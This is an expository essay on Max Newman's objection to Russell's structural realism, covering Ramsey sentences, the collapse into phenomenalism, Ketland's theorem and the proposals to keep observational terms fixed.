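# Newman's objection: why structure alone cannot fix what human terms mean

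## Russell's claim that we know only the structure of the unobserved world

In *The Analysis of Matter*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell (1927) argued that we know only the structure of the world outside our perceptions. The mathematician Max Newman (1928) objected in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* that such knowledge amounts to no more than knowing how many things there are. Philosophers of science still treat Newman's objection as a serious obstacle to structural realism, the modern descendant of Russell's view. A closely related argument about what connects words to things later appeared in the philosophy of language.

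### People, dots and lines

Newman used a map of acquaintances to explain when two systems have the same structure. The map has a dot for each person in a random collection of people, and a line between two dots whenever those two people know each other.

The people make up one domain, which is the set of things a theory or description is about, and the dots make up another. Each domain has a relation on it. Two people are related if they are acquainted, and two dots are related if a line joins them. The extension of a relation is the set of pairs it holds between, so the extension of "acquainted" is just a list of pairs of people. (For "between" the list would contain triples, and for a predicate such as "red" it would contain single things.) Matching each person with their dot gives an isomorphism, which is a one-to-one pairing of two domains under which a relation holds in one exactly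 where its counterpart holds in the other. Structure is what two systems of related things share when there is an isomorphism between them.

Newman's smallest example has four people. A knows B, B knows C, C knows D, D knows A, and the other two pairs are strangers. A map with a dot for each person and a line for each acquaintance is a ring of four dots. Someone who has only the map can work out that every member has exactly two neighbours, but cannot tell that the members are people or that the lines stand for acquaintance. Frigg and Votsis (2011), in *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism*, give a plainer case. Three people of different heights, three books at different prices and three suitcases of different weights have the same structure when ordered by "taller than", "more expensive than" and "heavier than" respectively.

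A term's extension, the set of things it applies to, doesn't fix its meaning either. Every creature with a heart has a kidney and vice versa, so "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" have the same extension but different meanings.

Knowing only a relation's structure still tells us a great deal about it. Russell's examples of shared structure were an accurate map, which has the structure of the region it covers, and a gramophone record, which has the structure of the music. He pointed out that two relations with the same structure share all their logical properties, meaning those one can state without naming any particular relation. Transitivity is one such property. "Before" is transitive because if one event comes before a second and the second before a third, the first comes before the third. "Taller than" is transitive too. The logical properties include everything mathematics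 can express about a relation, including the number of things it relates and the kind of space it generates.

An interpretation assigns things to names and extensions to predicates, which makes each sentence true or false. The same sentences may be true under many interpretations. Giuseppe Peano had derived arithmetic from five axioms about three undefined ideas, zero, number and successor, and Russell observed that any endless series with a first term satisfies them. If "number" means even number and "successor" means the next even number, every axiom still holds. So Russell knew that a formal system does not determine its own subject matter. He thought that one interpretation usually matters far more than the rest, and that for geometry and physics it is the one that ties the symbols to the empirical world. He reserved the word "interpretation" for the choice of that one, whereas logicians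 normally use it in the wider sense defined above.

### From percepts to their causes

Russell started from a causal theory of perception. When a person looks at the sun, light travels to the eye, a disturbance runs along the optic nerve, and the event called seeing the sun follows. The person knows this last event directly but can only infer the sun itself. Russell called events known directly in this way "percepts", and they include patches of colour, noises, smells and feelings of hardness.

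Russell admitted that the existence of outside causes for percepts cannot be proved. A world containing only what one person perceives and remembers would be fragmentary and absurd, but it would not contradict itself. He defended the belief in outside causes as a scientific hypothesis, on its ordinary merits. Suppose a gun goes off on a hilltop every day at noon. People at various distances see it fire and then hear it, and the delay grows with distance, regardless of how many listeners stand in between. We naturally conclude that something travels from the gun to each listener, even through places where nobody is listening.

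Russell holds that we can know only the structure of whatever causes our percepts. Suppose a listener hears a run of notes, each higher than the last. Russell assumes that different percepts have different stimuli, a stimulus being the event just outside the sense organ. The stimuli therefore differ too, and we may take it that they form a series in respect of some character that corresponds to pitch. The listener learns nothing about the character itself. The same applies to colour. In reasoning about the physical cause of a blue percept, we may use the difference between blue and red or yellow, but not the blueness itself. If one person saw red wherever another saw green, and green wherever the other saw red, neither could ever find out, and the swap would cause no errors in physics.

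The inference needs more than the rule about differences, which guarantees that the stimuli are distinct but does not fix their order. Frigg and Votsis therefore identify a second assumption in Russell, that relations among percepts correspond to relations among their causes with the same logical properties. They also report an objection from the philosopher Stathis Psillos that the rule about differences cannot by itself deliver an isomorphism, because several different causes might produce the same percept. Russell had already conceded that this happens. A man half a mile away looks the same whether or not he frowns, and of two glasses of water that look exactly alike, one may carry typhoid. For such cases he had the weaker notion of "semi-similar" systems, in which many causes may correspond to one percept. We may thus recover only part of the structure of the world. This limits Russell's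 theory but does not help him against Newman, whose argument applies even if we know the whole structure.

Russell concluded that the legitimate attitude to the physical world was "complete agnosticism as regards all but its mathematical properties." He held that we know both the quality and the structure of our percepts, but only the structure of their unperceived causes. Newman compared knowing only the structure to what a blind man could be told about a picture.

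### Why the view attracted him

In 1914, Russell had tried to do without unperceived things by defining every object of physics in terms of actual and possible sense-data. Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, find his explicit discussion of why he gave this up inconclusive. He wanted continuous laws of nature, with no gaps where nobody is looking, but "ideal" percepts that no one has would have filled the gaps equally well. They suspect that he was influenced more by relativity and quantum theory, which seemed to describe the world far more abstractly than common sense or classical physics had. A reduction to sense-data did not reflect that abstractness.

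Philosophers who believed in hidden causes of perception had usually concluded that these causes were unknowable, like Kant's things in themselves. Russell called this only very partially true. If structure passes along the causal chain from object to percept, we can know a good deal about things with which we have no acquaintance, his term for direct awareness. He had already made a stronger claim in 1919, in a passage that Demopoulos and Friedman quote at length. He argued that if there is a world behind the phenomena and it corresponds to them, it must have the same structure, so every proposition that people can communicate is true of both worlds or of neither. On this view, the two worlds can differ only in ways that words cannot capture and that do not matter to science.

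The position also made the mind-body problem less difficult. Physics does not describe the quality of physical events, so nothing in physics shows that they are unlike percepts. Russell did not think this proved that everything is mental, but it removed one reason for thinking that nothing outside the mind could be mental.

Newman found the division between structure and quality very attractive, and he applied it to a question Russell had passed over, whether matter consists of atoms. The best way to describe the passages, halls and tunnels of the London Underground, for example, is to draw a plan of each station and then a map of the network on which each station is a dot. A system "consists of atoms" in Newman's sense when it breaks up into groups in this way. This property is purely structural, so someone who knows only structure can still ask whether matter has it, even though nobody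 can perceive an atom. Newman thought the evidence showed that it does. He insisted that the question had to be settled by evidence rather than by definition, and his objection to Russell concerns whether Russell's theory allows that.

### Turning a theory into its Ramsey sentence

Later philosophers usually state Russell's view by dividing vocabulary into observational and theoretical terms, a division he did not use. An observational term, such as "blue", "hard" or "colder than", is a word whose meaning we take as already fixed by what people can observe. A theoretical term, such as "electron" or "gene", is a word for something unobserved, whose meaning has still to be fixed. The border is vague. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013), Rudolf Carnap, who did most to make the distinction standard, granted that observability comes in degrees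 and that any sharp line is a matter of choice. Russell counted unusually little as observed, only percepts, so "chair" and "rabbit" would be theoretical terms for him, like "electron".

Now take a very short theory, which Frigg and Votsis borrow from the philosopher Grover Maxwell: if a radium atom decays, there is a click in a suitably placed Geiger counter. Write R for "is a radium atom", D for "decays radioactively" and C for "is a click in the counter". In logical notation the theory is

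∀x [(Rx ∧ Dx) → ∃y Cy]

or, in words, for anything x, if x is a radium atom and x decays, then there is some y that is a click. "Click" is the observational term. "Radium atom" and "decays" are theoretical, so replace them with variables, X and Z, and put "there is an X and there is a Z" in front:

∃X ∃Z ∀x [(Xx ∧ Zx) → ∃y Cy]

This is the theory's Ramsey sentence, which amounts to the claim that there are two properties such that, if anything has both, there is a click. The terms "radium" and "decay" no longer appear. In general, a Ramsey sentence replaces a theory's theoretical terms with variables, so anyone who asserts it claims only that some properties and relations play the roles the theory describes.

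The original theory and its Ramsey sentence imply exactly the same purely observational sentences. Whoever accepts the Ramsey sentence still believes that there are properties behind the clicks, so the theory remains more than a summary of observations, but they no longer claim to know which properties these are. A full theory of radioactivity would tie these two properties to hundreds of others, and its Ramsey sentence would keep every tie. Even that many ties would not ensure that only radium could fill the first role.

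The device comes from *Theories* (1929), a paper by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey that Richard Braithwaite published after Ramsey's death, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey*. Ramsey compared the sentences of a theory to those of a story that begins "Once upon a time". We can reason about the characters without identifying them, provided we treat everything we say as part of one story. He added that the variables are to be taken "purely extensionally", meaning that all that matters is which things they hold of. In the preface to *The Analysis of Matter*, Russell had thanked both Ramsey and Newman for their help.

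Russell's position fits this form. If we know a theoretical property only through its structure, we know that something stands in a certain pattern of relations to other unobserved things and to our percepts, but we do not know what it is. "There is a property X such that…" expresses exactly this much, while the original theory, with "radium" in it, would claim more. Demopoulos and Friedman therefore present the Russell of 1927 as prepared to accept the Ramsey sentence as the proper statement of our scientific knowledge. Unlike his earlier programme, the Ramsey sentence does not require theoretical terms to be defined in observational ones.

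This is a reconstruction, and some specialists would rather keep the two separate. In *How not to be a Realist*, Votsis distinguishes a Russell version of structural realism from a Ramsey version. In the Russell version, we infer the structure of the world from the structure of perceptions, while in the Ramsey version we take it from successful theories. Newman's summary of Russell was simpler than either formula above. It said that there is some relation R with respect to which the external world has a certain structure W. This summary contains no observational words, whereas the Ramsey sentence for radium still contains "click".

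This bears on meaning as well as knowledge. On one influential view, a theoretical word gets its meaning from its place in a theory, so "force" means whatever Newton's laws and the laws of particular forces require it to mean. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) argues that to hold that the Ramsey sentence captures our knowledge is also to hold that theoretical terms mean what the theory's descriptions give them to mean. A translator may hope to apply the same idea to a whole language. "Rain" is related to clouds, wet streets and umbrellas, so if something in another system has a matching pattern of relations, it should be the counterpart of "rain". The other system might be a foreign language or an AI's world model, meaning its internal representation of how things are and how they change. If Newman was right, the pattern alone cannot identify the counterpart,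 because almost anything can occupy the matching place once the translator is free to choose the relations.

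## Newman's argument step by step

The objection depends on a fact about collections that Newman thought too obvious to need a general proof. For any collection of things, and any structure that a collection of that size can have, some relation among those things has that structure. So a person who knows only that some relation or other in the unperceived world has the structure W knows only how many things that world contains.

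### Carrying a structure across

In Newman's society of four people, A, B, C and D, the acquaintances form a ring. We can pair these people with four objects in a drawer: A with a cup, B with a spoon, C with a key and D with a coin. We then define a relation S that holds between two of the objects exactly when the people paired with them know each other. S holds between cup and spoon, spoon and key, key and coin, and coin and cup, and between no other pairs. The pairing is an isomorphism because we defined S to make it one. So the objects have a relation with the same structure as acquaintance among the four people, wherever in the drawer they lie.

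The general proof works in the same way. Ketland, in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification*, sketches it, and Votsis (2003), in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, prints a version for which he thanks Ketland. Let U be the domain of a system with structure W, and R the relation that gives it this structure. Let V be any collection with as many members as U, so that some one-to-one pairing f takes each member of U to a member of V. Now define a relation R′ on V:

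R′ = {(f(a), f(b)) : (a, b) ∈ R}

In words, R′ holds between two members of V exactly when R holds between their partners in U. Ketland calls R′ the "pushed forward" relation. f is therefore an isomorphism, so V has the structure W with respect to R′. If V has more members than U, the same construction gives part of V this structure.

For relations among three or more things, the pairs become triples and so on. For several relations, the construction is repeated for each. Smithson (2017), in *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument*, works through a case with two relations. All the theory claims about the unobserved world is that there are three different things x, y and z, a relation in which x and y both stand to z, and another in which z stands to x. Any three unobserved things make this claim true. They can be labelled x, y and z in any order. The first relation is then the list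 of pairs (x, z) and (y, z), and the second is the list containing only (z, x). The same method works for a theory with two hundred relations, though it needs more and longer lists.

Ketland gives an example closer to physics. A realist might hold that the instants of time, ordered by "before", have the same structure as the real numbers ordered by "less than". This would be false if, for instance, time came in smallest steps, with nothing between one instant and the next. If we replace the theoretical terms with variables, the theory becomes the claim that there is some set of things, and some relation on it, with the structure of the real numbers in order. That is true if the world contains at least as many things as there are real numbers, whatever the structure of time. There would also be relations on the same things with the structures of three-dimensional and seventeen-dimensional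 space, since Georg Cantor proved that a line has exactly as many points as either.

The same problem arises for the atoms that interested Newman. If we claim only that some relation groups the parts of matter as stations group the passages and halls of the Underground, any large enough collection makes the claim true. It is also true that another relation on the same parts does not group them this way. Demopoulos and Friedman treat this as central to the objection. Scientists discover the world's structure rather than stipulate it, so something must be wrong with a theory of knowledge on which they could discover only how many things there are.

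The proof makes some assumptions about what exists. We need only write down a list of pairs if the collection is four objects in a drawer. The infinite collections of physics require set theory, including the assumptions that there are infinitely many things and that there are enough sets of them. Demopoulos and Friedman point out that in the 1920s nobody had settled whether such assumptions belonged to logic, to mathematics or to neither, and that Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus* (1921) excluded them from both. A follower of Wittgenstein could therefore deny that logic guarantees the relation exists. But the *Tractatus* seems to leave mathematics with little more than a fragment of elementary arithmetic, which is far less than physicists use.

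### Counting the rings

The cup, spoon, key and coin can form exactly three different rings. We could have paired them with the four people in 24 ways (4 × 3 × 2 × 1), and each pairing gives a ring of objects that matches the people's ring, but many of these rings are the same. The ring depends only on which object is opposite the cup, meaning the one other object to which the cup is not related. That object can be the spoon, the key or the coin, and in each case the remaining two must be opposite each other.

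We can get the same number by counting symmetries. A symmetry of a structure is a way of rearranging its members that leaves the relation holding between exactly the same pairs. A ring of four has four rotations, counting the one that moves nothing, and four reflections, which makes eight symmetries. Pairings that differ only by a symmetry produce the same relation, so the 24 pairings produce 24 ÷ 8 = 3 different relations.

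A claim about the structure of a relation we have already picked out can rule out possibilities. Four people make six pairs, and each pair is either acquainted or not, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible states of acquaintance among them. Only three of these are rings, so the claim that acquaintance among the four forms a ring rules out 61 states. The claim that some relation among them forms a ring rules out none, and is true even if they are all strangers. The 64 states have eleven different structures, including the ring, the chain and the triangle with one person left over, and any four things have relations with each of these structures. Newman therefore held that the only important statements about structure concern the structure set up by "a given, definite, relation".

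Even with a given relation, some ambiguity can remain. Suppose we know who knows whom and want to match the four people to the four unlabelled dots on Newman's map. A can go on any of the four dots. B must then go on one of the two dots next to A's, which fixes the places of C and D. That makes 4 × 2 = 8 pairings that fit, one for each symmetry. We can't tell from the map which dot stands for A, because every dot has two neighbours and one dot opposite. Frigg and Votsis note that some structural realists favour unlabelled diagrams of this kind because only the lines can distinguish one dot from another.

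How much ambiguity remains depends on the structure. If one person knows three others who are strangers to one another, the map is a star. The middle dot must be the person who knows the other three, but those three are interchangeable, so six pairings fit. If three people are ordered by height, any rearrangement changes the order, so only one pairing fits.

Making a theory so intricate that only one thing could play each of its roles does not escape Newman's objection. The number of relations with a given structure, multiplied by the number of its symmetries, always equals the number of ways of ordering the domain, so fewer symmetries mean more rival relations. For example, ten things can form a ring in 181,440 ways, and the ring has 20 symmetries. The same ten things can form a single line, like people in order of height, in 3,628,800 ways, and the line has only the trivial symmetry. A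 rich structure may settle what each word stands for if a translator already knows which relations in the other language correspond to those in their own, but if the translator has to find the relations as well, a richer structure with fewer symmetries only adds candidates.

### Real and fictitious relations

Newman argued that Russell could not escape the objection by naming the relation. He took the relation Russell had in mind to be "causal continuity", which holds between events that directly adjoin one another in the causal order. If "causally continuous" merely labels whatever relation has the structure W, the name adds nothing to the claim that some relation has that structure. If we know anything more about causal continuity, we know something about the external world that is not structural, and Russell denied that we do.

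Another reply is that S is only an ad hoc list of pairs, not a proper relation. Newman agreed that his argument relies on Russell's generous definition, under which any condition that some pairs satisfy and others fail defines a relation. His example uses four objects, a, α, β and γ, and the condition "x is a, and y is α or β or γ". This relation links a to each of the other three and links no other pair, so its map is a star. Newman calls such a relation "fictitious", meaning that its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between. Acquaintance is "real" in the corresponding sense, since two people who know each other are connected by more than being listed as a pair.

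Suppose that only real relations count. Newman conceded that if we knew only that some objects exist, nobody could show that they have a real relation with the structure W. We could hardly name them, because we could not explain which object we meant by "this" and which by "that". But Russell claimed to know also that unperceived events have at least one structure, and Newman used that claim against him. To specify the structure we need a map made up of things we can identify and name, and each event can take the name of its counterpart on the map. If there are four events, we can call them a, α, β and γ. The relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" holds between a and each of the other three and between no other pair. This relation has the structure of a star, whatever structure we started with, and it is more than a list of pairs. Newman thought that a similar device would work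 for any number of events and any structure.

Demopoulos and Friedman make the more general point that whenever we can identify the members of a domain, we can use a real relation among other things to define one among them. For example, "paired with people who know each other" is a real relation among the cup, the spoon, the key and the coin, and it holds between the same pairs as S.

The naming step is less simple than Newman made it look. If the structure we know is the ring, eight ways of assigning the names fit it equally well, and nothing in the map determines which event is called "a", so someone has to choose. Any choice serves Newman's purpose, because he needs only a star with any one of the events in the middle. A critic could also object that such a relation concerns our labels more than the events. Newman admitted that it was perhaps trivial, but a trivial relation can still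 be real in the sense he had defined, so his opponent has to explain what triviality is.

Tightening the definition of "real" does not help the opponent either. Demopoulos and Friedman consider allowing only relations suited to appear in laws of nature, but the laws are part of what the theory was supposed to describe, so we cannot use them to decide which relations the theory is about.

### Important and trivial relations

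Russell used the word "important" for the interpretation of geometry in which a point is a place in physical space rather than a set of three numbers, its coordinates. Newman replied that Russell did not need a special notion of importance to distinguish the two interpretations, because the physical one involves our percepts and the numerical one does not.

That test chooses between two domains, places and numbers. Demopoulos and Friedman stress that Newman's difficulty arises after this choice. Suppose we have learned all we can from our percepts and have established that a theory is about four particular unperceived events, not four numbers. There are still three ring relations on those events. We perceive none of the events, and we know each relation only by the pattern in which it joins them, which is the same for all three. The observations that ruled out the numbers give us no reason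 to prefer one of these relations to another.

Votsis adds that different relations can share an extension. If someone paints a line between every two acquainted people in Newman's society, "acquainted" and "joined by a painted line" hold between exactly the same pairs. So even if we could settle on one of the three lists of pairs, we would not know which relation it came from.

Newman concluded that "importance" would have to be one of the basic qualities of the world, with no further explanation, and he called this absurd. (Carnap proposed something very like it in the same year, and the philosopher David Lewis later accepted privileged properties quite openly.)

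He also set out what a better classification would have to achieve. Let C be the favoured class of relations, which contains the one that gives the world its structure W. Newman laid down two conditions:

(a) The classification must apply to relations between unperceived events.

(b) Logic alone must not show that C contains another relation with whatever structure we care to name.

"Involves our percepts" fails (a), because a relation that holds only between unperceived events involves no percepts. "Real", in the sense of being more than a list, meets (a) but not (b), as the letters of different alphabets show. "Important" might meet both if we take it as basic, but then we cannot tell which relations it applies to.

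Even if somebody finds a class C that meets both conditions, Newman also wanted evidence that there are structures which no relation in C sets up. With such a class, "Some relation in C has the structure W" is no longer a truth of logic, but it could still happen to be true of every structure, and then knowing it would tell us very little. Newman thought that our experience of familiar things would lead us to expect that there are no such missing structures. Four colleagues, for example, may be related by acquaintance, by kinship, by sharing an office, or by having once played chess together. With enough patience one could probably find an ordinary relation among them for most of the eleven structures, without any tricks with alphabets. For the statement to tell us much, the relations in C must therefore be scarce, and defining C clearly does not ensure that they are.

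Newman recommended admitting direct knowledge of one relation between unperceived events. In a letter that same April, Russell conceded that he had never really meant that we know only structure.

### Two ways to read Russell's claim

Lutz (2017), in *Newman’s Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman’s Objection!*, argues that the objection can be read in two ways, depending on what we take Russell to mean by knowing a structure. He may have meant that we know only that some relations or other fit a description in which every non-logical word has been replaced by a variable. In that case, as Newman held, we know only how many objects there are. Or he may have meant that we know a particular structure up to isomorphism, which means we can't distinguish it from an exact copy. Lutz regards this knowledge, which covers "the structure of the relations between objects, but not their identity", as far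 from trivial. On this reading, Newman's objection merely restates what structural realists believe.

Newman's summary of Russell contains both claims. Newman first grants that we know the structure of the world "with regard to a certain relation R". He adds that we know nothing about R except that it exists, then uses "that is" to restate the whole as "There is a relation R such that" the world has the structure W. In the society of four, this restatement replaces a claim that is true in three of the 64 possible states with one that is true in all of them.

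The step is unfair if we are talking about a particular relation, as we are when we talk about acquaintance. In that case Lutz is right that knowledge of structure is substantial, but something must determine that our claim is about that relation and not one of its rivals. Saying that the structure belongs to the world itself does not help, because, as Newman pointed out, a mere collection has no structure until we supply a relation, and once we allow every relation, it has every structure its size permits. We could say informatively that the world contains a special relation with the structure W, even if we cannot say which relation it is, but "special" would then have to meet Newman's two conditions.

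Votsis defends the informative claim differently. He grants that the bare statement that some relation has a certain structure is empty, but argues that a result isn't worthless just because we could have reached it without looking. We can add 133 and 123 by arithmetic alone, but we can also count two piles of 133 and 123 objects and find that there are 256, which tells us something about the piles. Similarly, set theory supplies every possible structure, but observation shows which of them the relations among observable things actually have. Russell's assumptions then let us attribute those structures to the corresponding relations among the causes of those things.

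The comparison with counting fails because different relations give the same 256 objects different structures, whereas two piles have only one total, so 256 is right and 255 is wrong. Observation can favour one structure over the others only once a particular relation is specified. Votsis specifies it with the word "corresponding", which refers to the relation among the causes that produced the pattern we observed. This makes the claim informative, but it requires us to know that one relation is causally connected with another, which is more than knowing structure. Votsis does not think this singles out the relation completely. He argues that nobody can do that, and that realists have to accept some unintended interpretations.

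Many structural realists now describe theories as families of mathematical models, each consisting of a domain with relations on it, and claim that one of these models is isomorphic to the world. Some have suggested that this avoids Newman's problem. Frigg and Votsis report a reply by the philosopher Peter Ainsworth, who points out that Newman's argument never depended on stating theories as sentences. If the unobserved world is isomorphic to a model, it has relations that match those in the model, and it will have such relations as long as it contains the right number of things. *Relational Observables, Quiddities, and Structural Realism* (2025) raises the same worry about models, but goes on to defend a form of structural realism that is meant to avoid it. Using models doesn't by itself specify which relations a theory is about. Someone who knows only a relation's structure cannot pick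 it out by describing it, because any description they can give fits other relations with that structure equally well.

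## What changes when observational words keep their meaning

Real theories contain words such as "click", "blue" and "heavier than", which people understand before they learn any physics. Newman's summary of Russell left these words out, but a Ramsey sentence keeps them.

Zahar (2004), in *Ramseyfication and structural realism*, blames the problem on an oversight by Russell. Russell wrote as if we could discard our observations once we had inferred the structure of the outside world from them. Zahar agrees that a theory with no observational words would be empty. Its Ramsey sentence would mean only that the theory has a model, an interpretation under which it is true. If Russell had kept the observational words, an experiment could have refuted his theory, so it would not have been trivial.

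### Clicks without radium

Smithson also uses Maxwell's one-line theory about radium, whose Ramsey sentence is that there are two properties, X and Z, such that if anything has both, there is a click (C). As it stands, this is true whatever happens. Let X be "is a hydrogen atom" and Z be "is an oxygen atom". Nothing is both, so nothing can be both while the counter stays silent. The theory itself has a similar weakness, because it doesn't imply that any radium decays and so predicts no clicks. We can mend this by adding that some radium atom does decay. The theory now implies that there is a click, and its Ramsey sentence becomes

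∃X ∃Z {∀x [(Xx ∧ Zx) → ∃y Cy] ∧ ∃x (Xx ∧ Zx)}

or, in words, there are two properties such that something has both, and if anything has both, there is a click. In a world without clicks this is false, whichever properties we try. If we had replaced "click" with a variable too, a teapot could have stood in for the click, and the sentence would have been true even in a silent world.

Suppose that a counter clicks somewhere. Let X be "is an oxygen atom in the Moon" and Z be "lies more than a metre below the surface". Plenty of atoms have both properties, and there is a click, so the Ramsey sentence is true. These atoms have no effect on the counter, and they would satisfy the sentence even if radium did not exist. (In logic, "if p then q" is false only when p is true and q is false, so it requires no connection between them. One proposed repair of the Ramsey sentence strengthens this "if".)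 Any two properties will do, as long as some unobserved thing has both. The Ramsey sentence therefore amounts to the claim that there is a click and at least one unobserved thing.

Smithson notes that a Ramsey sentence is not strictly trivial, since it has all the observational consequences of the original theory. But people who take no view on whether atoms exist accept those consequences too. A structural realist also claims that the unobserved world contains relations of the kind the theory describes, and Newman's argument shows that this further claim is trivial.

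### The collapse into phenomenalism

Demopoulos and Friedman made the general claim in 1985. Suppose that a theory is consistent and that everything it implies about observable matters is true. They argued that its Ramsey sentence is then "a theorem of set theory or second-order logic", provided the domain has the right size. (Second-order logic is logic with variables for properties and relations as well as for things.)

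The argument extends Newman's. By a standard theorem of logic, a consistent theory has a model, though the model may consist of numbers or anything else. If the world contains as many things as the model, Newman's construction defines matching relations among things in the world, and these relations play the roles of the theoretical terms.

Demopoulos and Friedman conclude that Russell's realism collapses into phenomenalism, the view that statements about the physical world reduce to statements about perception. Russell held a version of this view in 1914 and thought he had abandoned it by 1927. Such a reduction requires at least that statements about the physical world follow from statements about perception. A truth of logic follows from every statement. So if Russell's claims about unperceived events are truths of logic, apart from an assumption about number, they follow from any statement,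 including "there is a blue patch". Russell therefore gets the result phenomenalists wanted without defining any physical object in terms of percepts.

It also follows that all theories with the same observational consequences are equally true. In Newman's question about atoms, for example, two theories might both fit every observation, although matter consists of atoms in one and is continuous in the other. The theories contradict each other, but their Ramsey sentences are both true if there are enough things, because different relations among the same things can have the two structures. Ketland cites a general proof by Jane English (1973) that Ramsey sentences that fit the observations cannot contradict one another.

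Zahar is not troubled by this. He compares it to the way a mathematician accepts that one set can have both an algebraic and a topological structure. But Newman was asking which structure matter really has, and the mathematician is not asking that about the set. Zahar allows a stricter realist to choose the more unified theory, on Einstein's principle that the world realises what is mathematically simplest, and to take only that theory's Ramsey sentence as describing the real structure of the world. But the other theory's Ramsey sentence is still true, so both structures exist. Calling one of them the real one brings back the notion of an "important" relation, which Newman had asked Russell to explain.

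The collapse is a problem only for someone who wants to be a realist. As Demopoulos and Friedman point out, we could accept that scientists stipulate the theoretical part of a theory and discover only the rest. Many philosophers of science in Russell's time did accept this. Russell was unusual in holding both that scientists discover the structure of the unobserved world and that they know nothing else about it.

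### Ketland's theorem

The argument as Demopoulos and Friedman stated it has a gap. When we pair a model of the theory with the world, things that click in the model must be matched with things that really click. A theory can imply nothing false about observable matters and still have no model that can be paired with the world in this way.

Ketland, in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification, II*, mentions an example by the logician Johan van Benthem, which we can retell with fence posts. Suppose we can observe the order of the posts in an endless row that has a first post. A theory describes this order correctly and adds one theoretical term, "haunted", with three conditions. Some post is haunted, the first post is not, and if a post is not haunted, neither is the next one. For any numbered post, we can prove that it is not haunted, but no proof in ordinary first-order logic covers the whole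 row. So the theory is consistent, and it implies nothing false about the order of the posts. Its models all contain extra posts that come after infinitely many others, and the haunted posts are among them. The real row has no such extra posts, so no collection of real posts satisfies these three conditions, and the Ramsey sentence is false.

Such cases need an infinite domain, but Frigg and Votsis take the gap seriously because most theories that involve numbers have infinite models. They also report Demopoulos's reply that he and Friedman had meant a stronger condition than that a theory's observational consequences are true. Ketland's 2004 theorem states such a condition.

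Ketland divides the domain into observed and unobserved things, and the predicates into three groups. Observational predicates apply only to observed things, theoretical predicates apply only to unobserved things, and mixed predicates relate observed things to unobserved ones. The Ramsey sentence keeps the observational predicates and replaces all the others with variables. He then needs two definitions:

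- A model is full if its variables for properties and relations range over every collection of things in its domain and every list of pairs, triples and so on, within the limits set by the three groups.
- A model is empirically correct if its observed part is isomorphic to the observed part of the world, with each observational predicate matched to the real property or relation it stands for.

The theorem is that a theory's Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has a full model that is empirically correct and has as many unobserved things as the world has.

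One direction is easy. If the Ramsey sentence is true, some relations in the world play the roles of the theoretical and mixed predicates. Assigning those relations to those predicates makes the world itself a model of the required kind.

For the other direction, suppose the theory has such a model. Since the model is empirically correct, there is an isomorphism φ from its observed things to the world's observed things. Since it has the right size, there is also a one-to-one pairing ψ of its unobserved things with the world's. As in Newman's argument, ψ carries every theoretical relation T in the model across to a relation T* in the world. A mixed relation M needs both pairings:

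M* = {(φ(a), ψ(b)) : (a, b) ∈ M}

These relations make the world isomorphic to the model, so the theory is true of the world under this interpretation, and its Ramsey sentence is therefore true.

In the proof, φ has to match clicks with clicks in the observed part of the domain, but ψ can match any unobserved thing with any other, so it may well send the model's radium atoms to oxygen atoms in the Moon. The size condition remains because the Ramsey sentence no longer contains words for the properties of unobserved things but still contains variables for the things themselves. Ketland explains this in *Ramsey sentence theorem (two-sorted)*, a blog post that restates the theorem. Even the size condition may be loose, since Frigg and Votsis point out that most theories have models of several sizes, in which case the Ramsey sentence does not determine how many unobserved things there are.

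Ketland's theorem assumes that a theory's axioms fit into a single sentence and that observed things are sharply divided from unobserved ones. He finds that division riddled with problems and adopted it only because his opponents rely on it. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey-Sentence Structuralism, II* (2013) lists three points a critic could question: the formalisation of theories, the definition of empirical adequacy and the range of the variables. Ketland expects the conclusion to survive most changes to them more or less intact. The range of the variables matters most, because the proof needs T* to count as a relation however arbitrary the list of pairs is. Ketland concedes that someone who admits only "natural" relations can avoid the conclusion, but that person has to assume from the start that the world contains such relations.

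### Words that apply to both observed and unobserved things

Many ordinary words do not fit into just one of Ketland's three groups. A thumb is part of a hand, a blood cell is part of a thumb, and a molecule is part of a blood cell. The first statement relates two observable things, the second an unobservable thing to an observable one, and the third two unobservable things. Ketland has to split "part of" into three predicates, and only the one in the first statement keeps its meaning. According to Frigg and Votsis, the philosopher Pierre Cruse objected in 2005 that this split is artificial. We can sometimes observe that one thing is larger than another, and we mean the same by "larger than" when we apply it to molecules. Cruse would therefore keep the meanings of such words wherever they occur.

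Keeping the meaning of observational words excludes many of the absurd interpretations. Suppose there are three clicks and only twenty unobserved atoms. Nine of the atoms are in a speck of radium chloride beside the counter, three of them radium and six chlorine, and the other eleven are oxygen atoms in the Moon. According to the theory, each click is triggered by a different atom, and any atom that triggers a click is a decaying radium atom in the speck. If "triggers" and "in the speck" both become variables, the first click can be matched with any of the twenty atoms, the second with any of the remaining nineteen and the third with any of the remaining eighteen, so "triggers" has 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible extensions. If "in the speck" keeps its meaning, the atoms in the Moon are excluded and 9 × 8 × 7 = 504 extensions remain. Only six of these match every click with a radium atom, and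 only one matches each click with the atom that actually triggered it.

We cannot exclude the chlorine atoms by adding to the theory that chlorine is stable and that the speck contains twice as much of it as radium, because "chlorine" is a theoretical term and so becomes a variable too. We can then assign any three atoms in the speck to the radium variable and the other six to the chlorine variable.

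Ketland proved a version of his theorem for Cruse's proposal. On that proposal, the Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has a full model that matches the world in its mixed relations as well as its observational ones. Its truth therefore depends on some facts about unobserved things, such as which of them are in the speck. But the theory's implications about purely theoretical relations among them still concern only how many of them there are. Frigg and Votsis draw a similar lesson from a theorem by Peter Ainsworth, in which observational predicates may apply to anything. They conclude that we learn that unobserved things stand in certain observable relations, but nothing about their unobservable relations.

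Russell had answered the objection in much the same way in his letter to Newman. He wrote that he had always assumed that percepts and unperceived events could be "co-punctual", meaning roughly that they overlap in space and time. We perceive co-punctuality when it holds between two percepts, so he claimed to know a relation that extends beyond perception, much as we keep using "in the speck" for atoms we cannot see. Demopoulos and Friedman object that Russell's theory of acquaintance in 1927 had seemed to exclude such knowledge, and that his later work relied on it without changing the theory or explaining why acquaintance now extended so far.

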